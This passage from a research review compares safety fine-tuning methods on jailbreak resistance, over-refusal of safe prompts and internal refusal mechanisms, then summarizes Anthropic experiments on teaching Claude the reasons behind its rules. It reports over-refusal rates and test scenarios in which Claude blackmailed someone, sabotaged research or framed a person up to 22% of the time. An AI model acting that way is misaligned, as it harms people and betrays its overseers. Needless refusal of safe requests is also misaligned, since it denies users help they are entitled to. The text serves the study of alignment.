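Ordinary SFT led every model to refuse more safe prompts than the other methods did, and it usually left the model easiest to attack. Caution alone doesn't easily explain this, because a model that was only more cautious would resist attacks better. ORPO protected best against unfamiliar jailbreaks. Reasoning reduced over-refusal more than ORPO did in two models, and almost eliminated it in Gemma. The figures in the last column come from a phrase search, so they may be too high.

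To see how each model computed a refusal, the researchers calculated a "refusal direction" by subtracting its average activations on harmless prompts from its average on harmful ones. In all three models, the directions after SFT and ORPO were more similar to each other than to the direction after SFT with reasoning. In Llama and Qwen, the difference between harmful and harmless prompts peaked in the middle layers after SFT or ORPO, but grew gradually through the network after SFT with reasoning.

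They also copied activations from one prompt's run into another's to find out which parts of the model affected refusal. The results depended on both the model and the training method. In Llama, a single attention head (a unit that moves information between tokens) had the strongest effect after SFT, and it worked against refusal. After training with reasoning, one feed-forward layer had the strongest effect, while ORPO spread the effect over several layers. In Gemma, SFT and ORPO both spread the effect evenly over many components. In Qwen, feed-forward layers had the strongest effect under all three methods.

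The researchers wanted a method that doesn't make refusal depend on a few components, lets a model be pushed toward safety without damaging its other abilities, and allows small, local changes to correct mistakes. To test the last two properties, they added the refusal direction to the models' activations. A moderate push reduced Llama's accuracy on general-knowledge questions from 28–36% to at most 4%, but left Gemma's almost unchanged. Pushing Gemma's ORPO version away from refusal cut its over-refusal from 31% to 20%, with little loss of safety. Changing a single attention head didn't work reliably in any model they tried it on.

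They conclude that no method had all three properties and call this a trilemma. That implies the properties conflict in principle, which can't be established from nine trained models. Some of the stated failures also don't match the definitions. The main objection to training with reasoning is that longer answers take more compute to generate, which isn't one of the three properties. They say ORPO fails to separate safety from usefulness because it over-refuses, but the ORPO-trained Gemma kept its general knowledge when they shifted its activations. The results do show that a method can improve both refusal rates and still leave a model hard to correct.

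Training with reasoning may also have hurt Gemma's general knowledge. Gemma answered 40–44% of general-knowledge questions after this training, compared with 53–55% after ordinary SFT, but the test had only 200 questions.

### Teaching the reasons behind the rules

The reasoning in that experiment explains a verdict on one request, but Anthropic has tried to teach broader principles. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic says it explains its reasoning because it wants Claude to "understand and ideally agree".

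*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments at Anthropic on whether reasons matter in training. The experiments concern agents with an incentive to misbehave, so they bear on refusals only indirectly. In the test scenarios, Claude could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in this way 22% of the time.

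The researchers first used SFT on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant faced a similar temptation and didn't give in, but the rate fell only to 15%. They then generated new transcripts with an added instruction to think carefully about ethics, and deleted the instruction before training. The assistant behaved equally well in both sets, but in the new one it discussed its values and obligations. Training on the new set lowered the rate to about 3%, and the results were similar when all the datasets had the same number of transcripts.

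In a third, even more efficient dataset, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice. Three million tokens of this advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of transcripts that resembled the test, and the resulting model also did better on a broader set of alignment tests. This is good evidence that the training affects behavior in unfamiliar situations, since giving advice is quite different from resisting temptation as an agent.

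The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. Claude rewrote each one before training to fit the constitution more closely, and without that step the rate was 19%. Rewriting can also change tone and thoroughness, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of explanations. The result is consistent with the finding in *Refuse without Refusal* that safety answers made up of reasons teach more than stock refusals. Neither the advice data nor the constitution has had a comparable public test on harmful and harmless requests with matched wording.

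### Further fine-tuning

The main experiments on WildJailbreak, safe-completions, SafeDPO and the three methods in *Beyond Shallow Alignment* all ended with safety training, so they can't show whether better data also makes refusals last longer when a customer adapts the model.

Kutasov and colleagues taught a smaller Claude model about the constitution with synthetic documents, in some cases followed by high-quality examples of good conduct, and then continued training with reinforcement learning. The models kept their advantage over one without this preparation. But the reinforcement learning also rewarded harmless behavior, so it was a much easier test than fine-tuning on ordinary instructions.

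*When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) tests something closer to what a customer might do. On Llama-3.1-8B, DPO on 5,406 filtered contrastive pairs worked better than DPO on the larger preference set. In a separate test, the researchers fine-tuned a DPO-trained Qwen2.5-1.5B model on harmless data. Its over-refusal rate fell from 69% to 32%, and its accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 62.5% to 36.5%. Cao and colleagues' results suggest that the over-refusal rate fell because harmless fine-tuning weakened the model's tendency to refuse any request, so the drop may not be an improvement.
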